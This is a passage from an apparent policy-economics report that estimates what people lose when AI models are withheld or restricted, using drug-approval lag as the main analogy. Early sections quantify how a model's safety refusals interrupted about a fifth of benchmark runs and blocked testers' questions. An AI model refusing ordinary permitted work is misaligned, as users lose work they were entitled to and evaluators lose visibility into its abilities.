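This is not the cost of withholding open models, because customers could already use them and chose not to. Nagle and Yue also calculated that people who used open models would have lost between $350 million and $1.23 billion if they had had to switch to closed ones. That is closer to what withholding open models would have cost, but it leaves out people who run models on their own machines or adapt them, and they may depend on open weights the most.

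The larger figure is still useful because it shows that people do not automatically move to the best substitute. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that open models now take about 13 weeks to catch up with a new closed one, down from 27 a year earlier. But some customers distrust the alternatives, and others have built their systems around a particular model. The $24.8 billion does not subtract the cost of changing those systems. An estimate that assumes everyone switches at once will be too low. In the invented case of two million users, the loss was $56 million if everyone switched to the rival's product after two months. It would be $88 million if only half did.

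### Measuring blocked capabilities

The loss from Fable 5's blocked topics is unusually easy to measure, because Mythos 5 is the same model with different safeguards. R&D World (2026) collected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and the older Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. The safeguards removed 3.7 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8, or about 70%.

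Safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. If those had been typical runs, the switch would have lowered the overall score by about one point (20.9% of the 5.3-point gap between the models). The actual drop works out to about 18 points per interrupted run, compared with 5.3 for typical runs. Either the safeguards tended to interrupt tasks where Fable 5 had the biggest advantage, or changing models partway through a task does extra damage. In both cases, the share of blocked requests is a poor guide to the benefit lost.

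OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 on the same test using OpenAI's own programming tool. A customer who already had GPT-5.5 would have gained less than a point by switching to Fable 5 and 4.6 points by switching to Mythos 5. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well models operate ordinary computer programs, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both scored 85.0, so the safeguards had no measurable effect there. Test tasks are harmless, but some of the real requests that resemble them may come from attackers, so not all of the lost performance is a lost benefit.

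Safeguards can also make the benefits harder to measure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so outsiders learned nothing from it about the new model's abilities.

Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's restriction on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect at least 30% of their traffic.

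### Benefits these methods miss

The studies of programmers are good at measuring common, short tasks but much worse at measuring rare successes. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a scientific model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. One result like that could be worth more than thousands of routine code changes, but it would not noticeably change a study's average.

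Private use leaves less of a record than programming does, but some researchers have tracked it through people's browsing. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* describes a study of several thousand American households that estimated ChatGPT made people 76 to 176% more efficient at productive online tasks. Much of that benefit would be free time, which measures of output don't count.

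Difference-in-differences can also underestimate a model's benefits when they spread to the comparison group. If Fable 5's users repair a library that everyone else's software depends on, the comparison group's work improves too, and that improvement is subtracted as if it would have happened without Fable 5.

Researchers also can't measure a loss this way until someone has used the model. When a developer gives a model only to approved users, researchers could compare those users with rejected applicants. But the developer approved the users it expected to do more good with the model, so the two groups would differ from the start. The comparison would be fair only if the developer chose by lottery among equally suitable applicants.

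## Drug lag measured by comparing countries and periods

Researchers have had only a few sudden interruptions from which to measure what people lose without an AI model. Critics of drug regulation have worked on a similar problem since the early 1970s, trying to measure what patients lose while a regulator examines a drug, or when the cost of approval stops a company from developing it. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, most of them compared the United States before and after a 1962 change in the law, or compared it with Britain.

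### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sedative with unusually low toxicity, and companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries. In 1961 it was found to cause severe birth defects when taken during pregnancy. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but it never reached the American market. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute recounts, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. The news about birth defects arrived in the meantime.

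Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that approving the drug would have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 people in the United States. Gieringer also thinks luck played a part. More laboratory tests might not have helped the FDA, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger. The delay protected Americans mainly because people in other countries took the drug first. If those countries had been equally cautious, the United States might have had the disaster itself.

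Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by passing the Kefauver-Harris amendments, under which companies also had to prove that a drug worked. The amendments ended automatic approval, gave the FDA authority over human trials, and limited advertising to claims the agency had approved. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, point out that the new rules would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. The drug's problem was safety, and the FDA had kept it off the market under the old law.

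Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) reviewed the evidence on what followed the 1962 amendments. The FDA approved an average of 56 drugs a year containing a compound never sold before from 1950 to 1961, and about 17 a year from 1962 on. But approvals had fallen from 76 in 1959 to 43 in 1961, before Congress passed the amendments in late 1962.

### Peltzman's before-and-after estimate

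The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the loss from the amendments in 1973. He assumed that companies develop new drugs in response to demand. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted each year's number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions people filled outside hospitals, their spending on doctors, and the number of new drugs that had already appeared. The equation accounted for about 80% of the variation in the yearly number of new drugs. He then used it to predict how many new drugs there would have been in each later year without the amendments. The actual number was less than half the predicted number, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

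To value the missing drugs, Peltzman estimated demand curves, which show how much of a product people would buy at each price. Consumer surplus is the area below the curve and above the price. In an invented example, new drugs cost $5 per prescription and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so the surplus is a triangle. When many good new drugs are available, the keenest buyer would pay $15 and people buy 100 million prescriptions, which makes the surplus half of $10 × 100 million, or $500 million. When fewer are available, the keenest buyer would pay $13 and people buy 80 million, which makes it half of $8 × 80 million, or $320 million. Consumers therefore lose $180 million because of the missing drugs.

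Peltzman subtracted the money that people no longer wasted on drugs that did not work. Suppose people buy the 100 million prescriptions only because they believe exaggerated claims, and would buy 80 million if they knew the truth. On the lower demand curve, the extra 20 million prescriptions are worth between $3 and $5 each, so people waste an average of $1 on each, or $20 million in total. The same difference in sales therefore counts nine times as much when good drugs are missing as when buyers are misled, which helps explain why Peltzman found so little benefit in the amendments. If the extra prescriptions were worthless, the waste would be $100 million.

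Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year because of missing drugs, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost more. They gained less than $100 million from reduced waste. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, equivalent to a tax of about 6% on drug sales with the revenue destroyed.

The low figure for waste depends on how many useless drugs companies sold before 1962. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs that did not work, so those drugs should have lost market share. From market share data and expert ratings, he concluded that at most about 10% of new drugs had been ineffective. An earlier study by James Jondrow found a similar rate but put benefits at 2.24 times costs, whereas Peltzman found that costs exceeded benefits. The two studies disagree mainly because Jondrow counted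 the higher cost of research but not the lost benefits of drugs that never appeared, which Peltzman included.

Critics also doubted that a demand curve shows what a drug is worth. Doctors choose the drug and insurers often pay for it, so sales may be a poor measure of what patients would pay. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins argued that without FDA review some doctors would prescribe too little of a good new drug, because they could not be sure it worked. Gieringer notes that worthless and even harmful patent medicines often made a lot of money. Grabowski took these objections seriously but thought the amendments' costs would probably still exceed their benefits under other ways of valuing drugs, as long as the amendments had caused the fall in the number of new drugs.

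### Britain as a control

The FDA denied that American drug law had made new drugs rarer. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the mid-1970s, argued that medical science had reached a plateau and used up its known ideas and tools. He showed that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply.

Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas used Britain to separate the two explanations. A shortage of ideas should have made research less productive in both countries, while the amendments should have caused a further fall in the United States. They measured productivity as the number of new drugs divided by spending on research and development. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, it fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole sixfold fall would have been attributed to the amendments.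 If American productivity would have fallen threefold without them, as Britain's did, the amendments account for only a twofold fall (6 ÷ 3). This agrees with their fuller analysis, which found that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of each new drug.

The calculation is a difference-in-differences that uses ratios instead of subtraction, so it assumes that both countries would otherwise have followed the same path. Grabowski's British data began in 1960, which left too few years before the amendments to check this. Britain had also tightened its own rules in the 1960s, and American law affected the British figures because American companies made around 40% of drug sales there. Their share of sales from newly introduced drugs in Britain fell from 54% in the mid-1960s to 15% in 1967–71, which Grabowski considers an "echo" of the American rules. Britain's tighter rules and this echo would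 both make the comparison understate the effect of the amendments, though measuring drugs per dollar of research reduces the second problem.

Schmidt also argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. By the FDA's ratings, the number of drugs offering a modest or major advance had stayed about the same since the mid-1950s, while the number offering little or nothing new had collapsed. Grabowski found the ratings unreliable, because the number of important drugs introduced in 1961 ranged from two to 15 across four lists that the FDA drew up between 1971 and 1974. If companies had dropped only the unimportant drugs, the average new drug should also have sold better after 1962, but it still accounted for about 0.1% of prescriptions. But market share is an imperfect guide to medical value, since a drug that saves a few people with a rare disease will never sell much.

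### What British doctors could prescribe

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that doctors in the two countries could use from 1962 to 1971. His later book with Lasagna gives updated counts for 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine. By the end of 1971, 82 of them were on sale in both countries, and 14 of those had reached both in the same year.

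| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries but introduced here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold only here | 77 | 21 |
| Total years of exclusive availability | 256 | 68 |

Wardell's *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* extended the comparison to March 1979 and found that three to four times as many drugs were still exclusive to Britain as to the United States. *The drug lag* (Kaitin and colleagues, 1989) covered 1977 to 1987. Britain got 114 new drugs first and the United States got 41 first, but the numbers available in only one country were much closer than before, with 70 only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. If the counts are comparable, Americans in the 1980s were more often waiting for a drug than going without it altogether.

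Such counts give a slight variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. To find out how much the drugs mattered, Wardell asked British specialists what would happen to patients on certain drugs if they had to switch to something else. The specialists expected that two thirds of patients taking beta blockers for severe angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) would have worse pain control, and a fifth would have a worse outlook. They thought that more than half of patients taking the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for kidney infections would notice no difference, but that 11% would need to go into hospital. Unlike the counts, the survey came close to measuring forgone benefit, though its answers were only impressions and covered patients for whom a doctor had already chosen the drug.

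Wardell also surveyed doctors at a leading American teaching hospital. On average they had heard of 1.6 of the 12 drugs on the list and wanted 0.7. Anyone who asked only these doctors would have concluded that the United States was missing very little. People without access to a product may not know enough about it to say what they have lost, so it is better to survey people who have it.

### Early release and its casualties

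According to Wardell, FDA commissioners in office usually denied there was a drug lag, and otherwise defended it as harmless or even beneficial. The claim that it was harmless depended on American patients having adequate substitutes. Wardell replied that drugs with similar average results can help different people. If two drugs each work for half of patients, having both could help anywhere from half to all of them.

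Those who claimed the lag was beneficial pointed to drugs that had caused harm abroad, mainly practolol. Britain approved this beta blocker, and its serious side effects were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use. Gieringer counts about 1,000 injury claims there. Donald Kennedy, who led the FDA in the late 1970s, defended the agency's demand for long animal studies of beta blockers on the grounds that some might cause tumors, and said the delay had spared Americans a potentially dangerous exposure. Wardell estimated that practolol, used optimally in heart attack patients, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year with manageable side effects. Both could be right, since a drug with serious side effects can still be worthwhile for people likely to die without it. But no American company had asked the FDA to approve practolol, so the agency was at most partly responsible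 for its absence.

Wardell and Lasagna thought that Britain had gained more from early access than it had lost through side effects. Kaitin and colleagues later found only a small difference between the countries in the number of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, but that number doesn't measure how many people each withdrawn drug had injured. Britain also watched drugs more closely once they were on sale, with 80 part-time doctors following up selected reports of harm. The comparison is therefore better evidence for faster approval combined with good monitoring than for faster approval alone.

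Grabowski proposed a similar system for the United States, called "gradual monitored release". Selected doctors and hospitals would get a drug much earlier than they otherwise would and report its benefits and harms before it became generally available, much as in a staged release of an AI model. Yale Brozen, an economist who wrote the foreword to Grabowski's book, expected the FDA to use the extra stage as another reason for delay. Grabowski agreed that the system would help only if the agency also required less before the first stage.

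### Estimates of lives lost

Some critics calculated how many people had died while waiting for particular drugs. The simplest method is to multiply the lives a drug could save each year by the length of the delay.

| Drug | Delay | Estimated deaths | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sleeping pill that is safer in overdose | 5 years | 1,200 | Wardell, cited in the foreword to Grabowski |
| Timolol, to prevent second heart attacks | 7 months | 4,000 to 5,800 | Gieringer |
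| Beta blockers for the same purpose, from the first evidence | 7 years | 45,000 to 70,000 | Gieringer |
| Streptokinase, to dissolve clots in heart attacks | 2 years | 22,000 | Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| Misoprostol, to prevent ulcers caused by painkillers | 9.5 months | 8,000 to 15,000 | Competitive Enterprise Institute |

The two estimates for heart attack prevention differ greatly because they start the delay at different dates. The lower one starts in 1981, when researchers published a large study of timolol, and the higher one starts in 1974, with the earliest clinical evidence for beta blockers. A regulator that acted on the first sign of benefit would save more lives in this case but would also approve more drugs whose early results failed to replicate.

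The streptokinase estimate starts with the 700,000 Americans hospitalized with a heart attack each year, 9% of whom died in hospital, and assumes that the drug would have prevented 18% of those deaths, or about 11,000 a year. The misoprostol estimate is weaker because it applies the drug's 94% success in preventing ulcers to the 10,000 to 20,000 people who died each year from ulcers and their complications, as if everyone at risk would take it. If only a tenth of them did, the delay led to roughly 740 to 1,500 deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute acknowledges that a new drug takes time to spread, but argues that earlier approval would have brought every later stage of its use forward by the same nine and a half months. This is a reasonable way to treat slow adoption, but it still requires an estimate of how many people will eventually use the drug.

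These were also drugs that had succeeded, and critics had an incentive to pick the most striking ones. Both Gieringer and the Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted to let patients buy unapproved drugs with a warning. The institute proposed counting the lives lost for every newly approved drug, which would reduce this bias but still leave out drugs that were never approved. Suppose the FDA holds ten drugs for a year, then approves eight and rejects two as dangerous. Each of the eight would have saved 500 people in that year, and each of the two would have killed 1,500. A count based on the approved drugs shows 4,000 lives lost to delay, but the net loss is 1,000 because the wait also prevented 3,000 deaths.

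Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner in the late 1980s, agreed that such a count was possible and said that nobody had made one. He thought others should do it because the agency was already struggling to meet its deadlines. Young also defended the FDA's caution over TPA, another clot-dissolving drug, citing the risk of strokes. The agency's advisers had wanted evidence that patients lived longer, not just that their clots dissolved. Researchers had stopped a trial early because TPA seemed so much better than streptokinase, but a later study cast doubt on its advantage. That does not prove the wait was worthwhile, but it shows why an impressive early result may not be enough to justify approval.

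Gieringer estimated the combined effect of new drugs on the death rate, to avoid having to choose individual drugs. With the help of medical experts, Gieringer concluded that new drugs had lowered the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 Americans between 1950 and 1977. For a population of about 200 million, each decade of progress therefore saved 37,000 to 76,000 lives a year. Delaying all new drugs by one year would postpone those gains by a year, so 37,000 to 76,000 more people would die per decade. For delays of eight to 19 months, Gieringer put the loss at 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade, with tuberculosis drugs left out of the lowest figure. By comparison, the United States had avoided 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and injuries per decade by being stricter than other developed countries.

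Gieringer admits that most of the drugs behind these gains came out before 1962, when the FDA caused little delay. The estimate therefore shows how much harm a delay could have done, not how many people the amendments killed. Faster approval also does not always lead to faster use. Doctors made little use of blood pressure drugs for more than a decade, until a public education campaign. The figure for harm avoided is just as uncertain, because it depends mostly on three disasters in 30 years, and Gieringer thinks FDA review would probably have missed one of them. One more disaster like thalidomide, or one fewer, would change the figure greatly. Later studies have measured the effects of approval speed in dollars and life-years.

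### What could stand in for Britain

Peltzman's method would be hard to apply to AI because it needs a stable trend to project forward. Peltzman had 15 years of data under one law, but AI developers change their models, prices and safeguards every few months. Anyone projecting last year's trend would probably attribute the effects of many unrelated changes to one company's caution.

A region where an AI product launched late could be studied as the United States was in the research on drug lag. For example, Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but people in the European Union had to wait until July. Researchers could compare how people's work changed in both regions after the first launch, and then check whether the late region caught up after its own. A finding that output grew two percentage points more in the early region would be more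 convincing if the late region gained about two points once it got the model too.

This requires that the regions followed similar trends before the launch, and that the launch was late for a reason unrelated to how useful people would find the product. A developer that launches first where it expects the most demand breaks the second condition. People in the later region must also be unable to get the model early, which is harder to ensure with software than with drugs because users can hide their location. A developer may also weaken a model everywhere to satisfy the strictest region, and the comparison would not capture any of that loss.

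The export controls of June 2026 allow a smaller but less confounded comparison. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, while foreign participants in Project Glasswing were still waiting in July. Anthropic had approved the foreign participants before the controls, and the government delayed their access because of their location, not because it expected them to benefit less. Researchers could compare how many flaws each group repaired in its own software during that period, excluding repairs to shared software because those help both groups.

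When a developer withholds a model everywhere, the closest thing to a comparison country is a rival that has already released a similar model. Researchers can learn about the benefits of such a model from the rival's customers and about the harms from its abuse reports, provided the two models have similar abilities, safeguards and numbers of users. The services that sold voice cloning while OpenAI held back Voice Engine could have supplied both kinds of evidence. But people can use the rival's product instead of the withheld model, so its customers' gains are a better guide to what everyone lost before the rival's release than to what they lose afterwards.

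## Drug approval speed in dollars and life-years

The critics who compared countries and periods usually estimated the harm prevented by slow approval separately from the benefits lost, and much more roughly. In the 2000s, economists began to combine the two in one calculation. Their main test case was a 1992 law that sped up the FDA's reviews, and their results depended heavily on how many deaths they attributed to one painkiller.

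### Faster reviews from 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA when they apply for approval of a drug, and the agency commits to answering by a deadline. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) reports that the fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004, and that fees came to cover close to half the cost of drug reviews. The FDA had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months (later ten), and on 90% of priority applications, which often concern diseases without a good treatment, within six. A refusal or a list of problems to fix also met the deadline.

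The average time from application to approval fell from 28.2 months in 1987–92 to 18.6 months in the law's first five years and 16.1 months in the next five. But it had been falling since at least 1979, so the law could not explain the whole decline. Philipson and colleagues used data on 662 drugs to separate the law's effect from the earlier trend, controlling for factors such as the type of disease and whether the drug had priority. They found that approval times fell by about 1.7% a year before the law, 9 to 10% a year in its first five years, and about 5% a year in the next five. They then removed the extra decline to predict when the FDA would have approved each drug without the fees.

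### Benefits and harms in one sum

The method treats each drug as a stream of yearly values that starts when the FDA approves it and ends when it leaves the market. In simplified form:

W = Σₜ βᵃ⁺ᵗ wₜ

Here a is the number of years until approval, and t counts the years the drug has been on sale. The value in each year, w, is patients' consumer surplus plus the company's profit. The discount factor β makes later years count for less (at a 3% rate, it is 1/1.03). The formula covers both wrongful delay and wrongful release, because a delay lowers the total when a drug does more good than harm (w is positive) and raises it when the drug does more harm than good (w is negative).

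Philipson and colleagues had no direct measure of what drugs were worth to patients, so they estimated it from sales. They assumed that making a drug costs about 20% of its price, because prices fall to roughly that level once other companies can sell copies. In their high case, patients' surplus while the patent lasts is half the company's profit, which follows if demand is a straight line. In their low case, patients get no surplus until the patent expires.

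Faster approval was worth $11 billion to companies and $7 billion to $19 billion to patients, or $18 billion to $31 billion in total. The published version, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), put the total at $14 billion to $31 billion. The $31 billion figure is about $109 million for each of the 284 drugs with sales data.

The 2005 version also expresses the gain as 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The researchers got this range by dividing the dollar gain by $100,000, a common value for a year of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. A baldness treatment would therefore add as many "life-years" as a heart drug with the same sales.

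To estimate the harm, they looked at nine drugs that companies had submitted after the law passed and later withdrew for safety reasons. The FDA's database of suspected side effects listed 3,252 deaths linked to these drugs, which they converted to about 55,600 lost life-years. They called this an "extreme upper bound" because it attributed all these deaths to faster review and assumed that the nine drugs had helped nobody, but it left out about 16,000 hospitalizations that did not end in death. They also found no clear change in the share of drugs withdrawn, which was 2 to 3% both before and after the law, though withdrawals were too rare for a modest change to show up.

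On these figures, the gain was about three to six times the harm, but the ratio depends on the value assigned to a life-year. At $300,000 per life-year, which the researchers also considered, the same dollar gain equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, so the low estimate is barely above the harm.

The method also assumes that a delay shifts a drug's time on the market without shortening it. Suppose a drug is worth $1 billion a year for ten years. Approving it a year late loses only about $260 million, because patients still get ten years of use, just later. But if a better drug will replace it on a fixed date, the delay costs a full year of use, or $1 billion.

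### The deaths from Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug for increasing the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx using the FDA's database of reports from patients, doctors and companies who suspect that a drug has caused harm. When an older person with arthritis has a heart attack, people may not suspect the painkiller. The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, and reviews have found that for some kinds of drug, 94% of harmful effects go unreported.

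Samuel DeCanio redid the calculation in 2024 with a different count of deaths, based on a study by David Graham and colleagues. Graham's team had used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organization, to compare the risk of a heart attack among Californians who took Vioxx between 1999 and 2001 with the risk among people taking similar painkillers. They scaled up the difference to all Vioxx prescriptions in the United States and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, 38,720 to 61,600 people died, which is 29 to 46 times the number in the reports.

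DeCanio kept the rest of the original method, including its estimate that each person who died lost an average of 16.2 years. The low cost estimates below use $100,000 per life-year and a 9% discount rate, and the high estimates use $300,000 and 3%.

| | Voluntary reports | Graham, low | Graham, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost | 21,815 | 627,264 | 997,920 |
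| Cost | $1–5 billion | $32–146 billion | $51–232 billion |
| $31 billion gain minus this cost | +$26 to +$30 billion | −$1 to −$115 billion | −$20 to −$201 billion |

The harm from a single drug therefore turns the whole program's gain into a loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. The $1 billion figure is probably too low, because it uses the highest estimate of the gain and discounts the harm at 9% but the gain at only 3%. Discounting both at 3% raises the loss to about $18 billion.

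Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that Graham's numbers were "not real deaths" but the output of a model with many assumptions. Nobody can name the 38,720 people, but the same is true of the patients who benefited from faster approval, so an analyst who counts estimated lives as benefits has to count them as losses too. The conclusion also doesn't depend entirely on Graham's study. If the database missed 94% of deaths from Vioxx, the true number was about 22,500. At $100,000 per life-year and a 3% discount rate, those deaths would cost about $28 billion, nearly as much as the highest estimated gain.

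### How much of the harm came from faster review

A more serious objection is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the user fees. DeCanio acknowledges this, and attributes all of the drug's harm to the fees only because Philipson and colleagues had done the same. DeCanio's figures show that their "extreme upper bound" was much too low, but not that the user-fee law did more harm than good.

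That depends on what a slower FDA would have done. If it would have refused Vioxx, faster review caused all the deaths. If it would have approved the drug a year later, and Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, faster review caused only about a fifth of the harm, since the drug was on sale for roughly five years. The cost would then be $6 billion to $46 billion, and the program's result would range from a gain of $25 billion to a loss of $15 billion. But researchers might have needed just as many years of use to discover the danger, in which case a later approval would have led to a later withdrawal and about as many deaths.

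The law did net harm only if faster review caused more than a certain share of the damage from Vioxx. That threshold ranges from 13% to 96%, depending on the number of deaths, the value of a life-year and the discount rate. Nobody knows the actual share. DeCanio writes that Merck understood the heart risk before the approval, so a longer review might have uncovered it. But reviewers would not have found evidence that was missing from the application by spending more months on it.

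Even so, at the lowest estimate of $32 billion, the harm from Vioxx alone equals the average gain from almost 300 drugs. Harms this large and rare are easy to miss in a safety record. If one drug in 300 does such damage, a regulator that speeds up 100 approvals has a 72% chance of seeing no such case, and could conclude that faster approval does almost no harm. For the same reason, an AI developer's record of harmless releases is weak evidence about rare disasters.

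### What a year's delay costs patients

Sales are a poor guide to what patients lose when they die before a drug arrives. Philipson, Sun and colleagues (2009), in *A Re-examination of the Costs of Medical R&D*, measured this loss more directly for three successful treatments. They estimated how long patients diagnosed in each year would survive if the treatment arrived on its actual date, earlier, or later. They then calculated how much of their lifetime income people would give up for the better chance of survival, and subtracted what they would spend on the drug.

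For example, they estimated that a person diagnosed with AIDS in 1990 would have paid about $307,000 for the combination therapy that transformed treatment in the mid-1990s. Getting it a year sooner would have been worth another $18,400. It would have been worth nothing to someone diagnosed in 1997 or later, because the therapy was already there. The researchers added up these amounts, minus the extra spending, for everyone diagnosed from 1984 on:

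| Treatment | Gain to patients from one year's earlier entry | Gain to producers |
|---|---|---|
| Combination therapy for AIDS | $19 billion | $4 billion |
| Herceptin, for breast cancer | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Rituxan, for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma | $310 million | $330 million |

By comparison, an extra year in the final stage of human trials adds only about $40 million to the cost of developing a drug. Studies of drug development usually count that cost and leave out the much larger loss to patients. Companies have little reason to account for that loss, because they get only part of the gain when a drug reaches the market sooner. For the AIDS therapy, producers would have received about a sixth of that gain.

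The AIDS figure is less certain than it looks, because more than three quarters of the gain comes from people diagnosed between 1984 and 1987 and so depends on how many of them were still alive a decade later. The researchers predicted that number with a statistical model that included an assumption about how the therapy would change survival. As in the earlier counts of lives lost, all three treatments were successes, so the results measure only the loss from delaying a drug that works.

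### A vaccine six months later

Delay can also, in rare cases, cause extreme losses. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) argues that COVID-19 vaccines were such a case, and that their benefits are easier to identify than those of the drugs that Peltzman estimated the 1962 amendments prevented. Everyone knows which disease a pandemic vaccine targets and what people gave up to avoid catching it.

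In the working paper, Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates the cost to the United States of a six-month delay in two ways. The simpler one counts deaths. It assumes that 500,000 people a year would die without a vaccine and that the vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths. It values each at $2.1 million, well below the usual $10 million or so, because those who died were mostly old or ill and had fewer years left:

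0.5 years × 500,000 deaths × $2.1 million × 0.9 ≈ $0.47 trillion

The first method misses what people lose by protecting themselves. Someone who closes a restaurant and stays home may never catch the disease but still loses a lot. The second method adds the value of the activities that a vaccine would let people resume. Mulligan's earlier article, *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic*, estimated that a full shutdown of nonessential activity costs almost $9 trillion a year and reduces private production by about a quarter. A six-month delay would cost about $0.5 trillion in lost activity if a vaccine raised production by 3%, and about $1.7 trillion if it raised production by 10%. With deaths included, the total is $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

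Even the low figure is about 20 times the highest estimated gain from a decade of faster drug reviews. However, it describes a hypothetical delay, not one the FDA caused. The agency authorized the first vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after Moderna made its first batch for human trials. The estimate also assumes people would have gone back to normal soon after getting the vaccine. The production gain of 3 to 10% is another assumption, and the result is proportional to it.

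Mulligan also points out that people who could not get a vaccine relied on substitutes that needed no approval and that nobody had tested, such as closing schools or skipping medical appointments. Some of these did serious harm. A regulator that compares a new product with doing nothing will overlook that harm, because people rarely do nothing while they wait. Customers who are refused a carefully monitored AI model may likewise turn to one with weaker safeguards, as some people who wanted cloned voices probably did. But Mulligan notes that a rushed approval could damage the FDA's reputation, and people who stop trusting a regulator may refuse the next vaccine it approves.

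### A standard of proof for each disease

If the two errors have different costs for different diseases, a regulator should not demand equally strong proof for every drug. By convention, a trial's threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what the threshold would be if the aim were to minimize expected harm to patients. Leaving out some details, the expected harm is:

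p₀ × (N × c₁ × α + n × c₁) + p₁ × (N × c₂ × β + n × γ × N × c₂)

The first half covers drugs that do not work, and the second half covers drugs that do. N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a good one is β (not the discount factor above). The harm per patient from a useless drug's side effects is c₁, and the harm per patient from going without a good drug is c₂. The terms with n represent harm during the trial, when participants may be taking a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one. γ measures how much each added participant extends that wait.

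Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the two harms from national statistics on death and disability. They set the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where 1 is death. The harm of going without an effective drug was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many patients survive. They assumed a new drug was equally likely to work or not, and chose the trial size and threshold that gave the lowest expected harm.

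| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

An example shows why the thresholds differ so much. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of which work, in trials with 1,027 patients per group. At the usual 2.5% threshold, the regulator approves about 404 of the 500 good drugs and 12 or 13 of the useless ones. At 27.9%, it approves 494 good drugs and about 139 useless ones, which is 90 more good drugs and 127 more useless ones. If each drug would have the same number of patients, the added benefit is 90 × 0.71 = 64 units and the added harm is 127 × 0.07 = 9 units. For prostate cancer, the same change would add only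 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 units of benefit, which is less than the 9 units of harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo report similar ranges in the 2019 version, published with Leah Isakov, which puts the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Critics who call the FDA too cautious and those who call it too lax can therefore both be right, but about different diseases.

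The weak point is the single figure for side effects. An average of 0.07 may suit ordinary drugs, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the harm from Vioxx. A regulator that expected a small chance of very serious side effects would have to raise c₁, which would make the best threshold stricter.

The FDA has become more open to the statistics behind this approach, though not necessarily to varying its standard of proof. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on trials that formally combine new results with what researchers already knew. Most of the guidance's examples use data from earlier trials or similar groups of patients. The FDA had promised the guidance to drug companies when Congress last renewed the user fees they pay.

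### Where AI differs from drugs

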